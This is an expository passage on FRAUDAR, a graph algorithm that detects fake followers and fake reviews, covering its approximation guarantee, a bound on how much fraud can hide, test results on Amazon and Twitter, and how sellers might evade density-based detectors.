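Checking every possible set would take too long, so FRAUDAR starts with the whole graph and repeatedly removes the account or customer whose links contribute least to the score. It records the score after each removal and returns the highest-scoring set. The running time grows almost in proportion to the number of links.

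The set FRAUDAR returns always scores at least half as high as the best possible set, $S^*$. Every member of $S^*$ must contribute at least $g(S^*)$ in link weight, since removing a weaker member would raise the score. Just before FRAUDAR removes the first member of $S^*$, that member contributes the least of all the remaining nodes, so each of them contributes at least $g(S^*)$. Adding up the contributions counts each link twice, so the set at that point scores at least half of $g(S^*)$.

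From this, Hooi and colleagues derive a limit on fraud. Suppose the seller uses $m$ accounts to serve $n$ customers, and at least a share $\lambda$ of each customer's followers are fake, since a smaller boost would hardly be worth paying for. Each customer then has at most $m/\lambda$ followers, so each fake link weighs at least $1/\log(m/\lambda+5)$. If the set that FRAUDAR returns scores $\hat g$, no set in the graph can score more than $2\hat g$. The number of fake links is therefore at most

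$$2(m+n)\,\hat g\,\log(m/\lambda+5).$$

On reviews from TripAdvisor, the seller could create less than 2% of the possible links with 50 fake accounts, 100 to 1,000 products, and half of each product's reviews fake. For 1,000 products, that is fewer than 1,000 fake reviews, or less than one per product on average. The limits were looser for the other three datasets, and loosest for Amazon.

The limit restricts how dense a fraudulent group can be, but it does not guarantee that the group FRAUDAR returns is fraudulent, because FRAUDAR would return a denser honest community first. Hooi and colleagues acknowledge that FRAUDAR is unlikely to find a fraudulent group that is much less dense than the densest honest groups, so a careful seller may avoid detection by staying well below that density. The limit also depends on $\lambda$. An already famous customer who buys a few more followers adds little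 to the score, but also gains little.

### Tests on Amazon and Twitter

Hooi and colleagues planted 200 fake accounts and 200 dishonest products among 2,000 reviewers and 2,000 products from Amazon. They tested fraud with no camouflage, random camouflage, camouflage aimed at popular products, and hijacked accounts. In the two camouflage tests, each fake account had about as many camouflage links as fraudulent ones. FRAUDAR found the fake accounts with an F1 score above 0.95 in all four tests once the accounts had made at least 4% of the possible links, or about eight reviews each. SPOKEN, an older method, reached 0.9 only without camouflage and when the accounts had made more than 6% of the possible links. The honest reviewers averaged little more than one review each, so the planted accounts stood out more than they would on a busier site.

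They also ran FRAUDAR on a record of Twitter from July 2009, with 41.7 million users and 1.47 billion follows. It returned a block in which 4,031 accounts made 68% of all possible follows to 4,313 others. The researchers mixed 125 accounts from each side of the block with unflagged accounts, so that the people judging them did not know which ones FRAUDAR had flagged.

| | Detected followers | Detected accounts they followed | Similar follower counts, not detected | Random, not detected |
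|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged fraudulent, or deleted or suspended | 57% | 40% | 25% | 12% |

Among the detected accounts, 41% of the followers and 26% of those they followed had posted advertisements for either of two services that sell followers. Excluding deleted, protected and suspended accounts raises these shares to 62% and 42%. The majority reported in the paper's abstract is true only of the followers, and only after this exclusion. Still, such advertisements were very rare among accounts FRAUDAR did not flag, and many of the advertisers had stayed on Twitter for seven years.

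If the same sample is representative, about 1,700 of the 4,031 detected followers had working accounts and no visible sign of fraud. Some may have been fraudulent anyway, but a company that automatically suspended the whole block would have had no other evidence against them. A wrongful suspension harms a user, which is worse than wasting a few minutes of an analyst's time on an unnecessary inspection.

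### How sellers could adapt

Camouflage cannot lower FRAUDAR's score, but a seller can make the block less dense. *FraudTrap* (2018) describes sellers who do this by spreading their work over more accounts. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which ten customers each buy 20 followers.

| Fake accounts | Customers each account follows | FRAUDAR score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 2.07 |
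| 100 | 2 | 0.56 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.30 |

The customers get the same number of followers in every row, but the seller needs ten times as many accounts to lower the score by about 86%. This is consistent with the limit on fraud, which rises with the number of accounts. Hooi and colleagues cite market prices of $20 to $100 for 1,000 followers, so the 200 follows would earn the seller between $4 and $20. FRAUDAR makes it hard for a seller with few accounts to hide, but does much less against one who can create or hijack accounts cheaply.

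*FraudTrap* argues that this tactic limits the performance of density-based detectors such as FRAUDAR. The claim comes from the designers of a competing detector, but the arithmetic supports it. The paper's other version, *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018), proposes comparing the customers with each other and looking for groups in the resulting similarity graph. However, no two customers in the last row of the table share a follower, so a comparison based only on shared followers would find no similarity between them.

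Other detectors add evidence that a seller would have to disguise. *HoloScope* (2017) combines the links with sudden bursts of activity, and reports a higher F-measure than its competitors on Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service. A seller could avoid bursts by delivering the followers slowly, if the customers were willing to wait. *EnsemFDet* (2019), which looks for fraud in shops' promotional campaigns, keeps FRAUDAR's lower weight for popular targets but searches for several separate dense groups, so it is less likely to miss one just because another is denser.

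Some of FRAUDAR's resistance to camouflage comes from searching the whole graph. *Constant-Factor Local Approximation for Bipartite Densest Subgraph* (2026) studies a cheaper search that starts from one suspicious account and explores only its surroundings, so that the cost does not depend on the size of the network. For a group in which $k$ accounts all link to the same $k$ targets, and every member also has $D$ camouflage links, the search is guaranteed to find a group with a density of at least a constant times

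$$\frac{k}{1+\log_2\big((k+D)/k\big)}.$$

The guarantee falls to half of its original value when there are as many camouflage links as real ones, and to a quarter when there are seven times as many. The fraudulent group is as dense as before, but the search covers more honest accounts and may return a less dense group.
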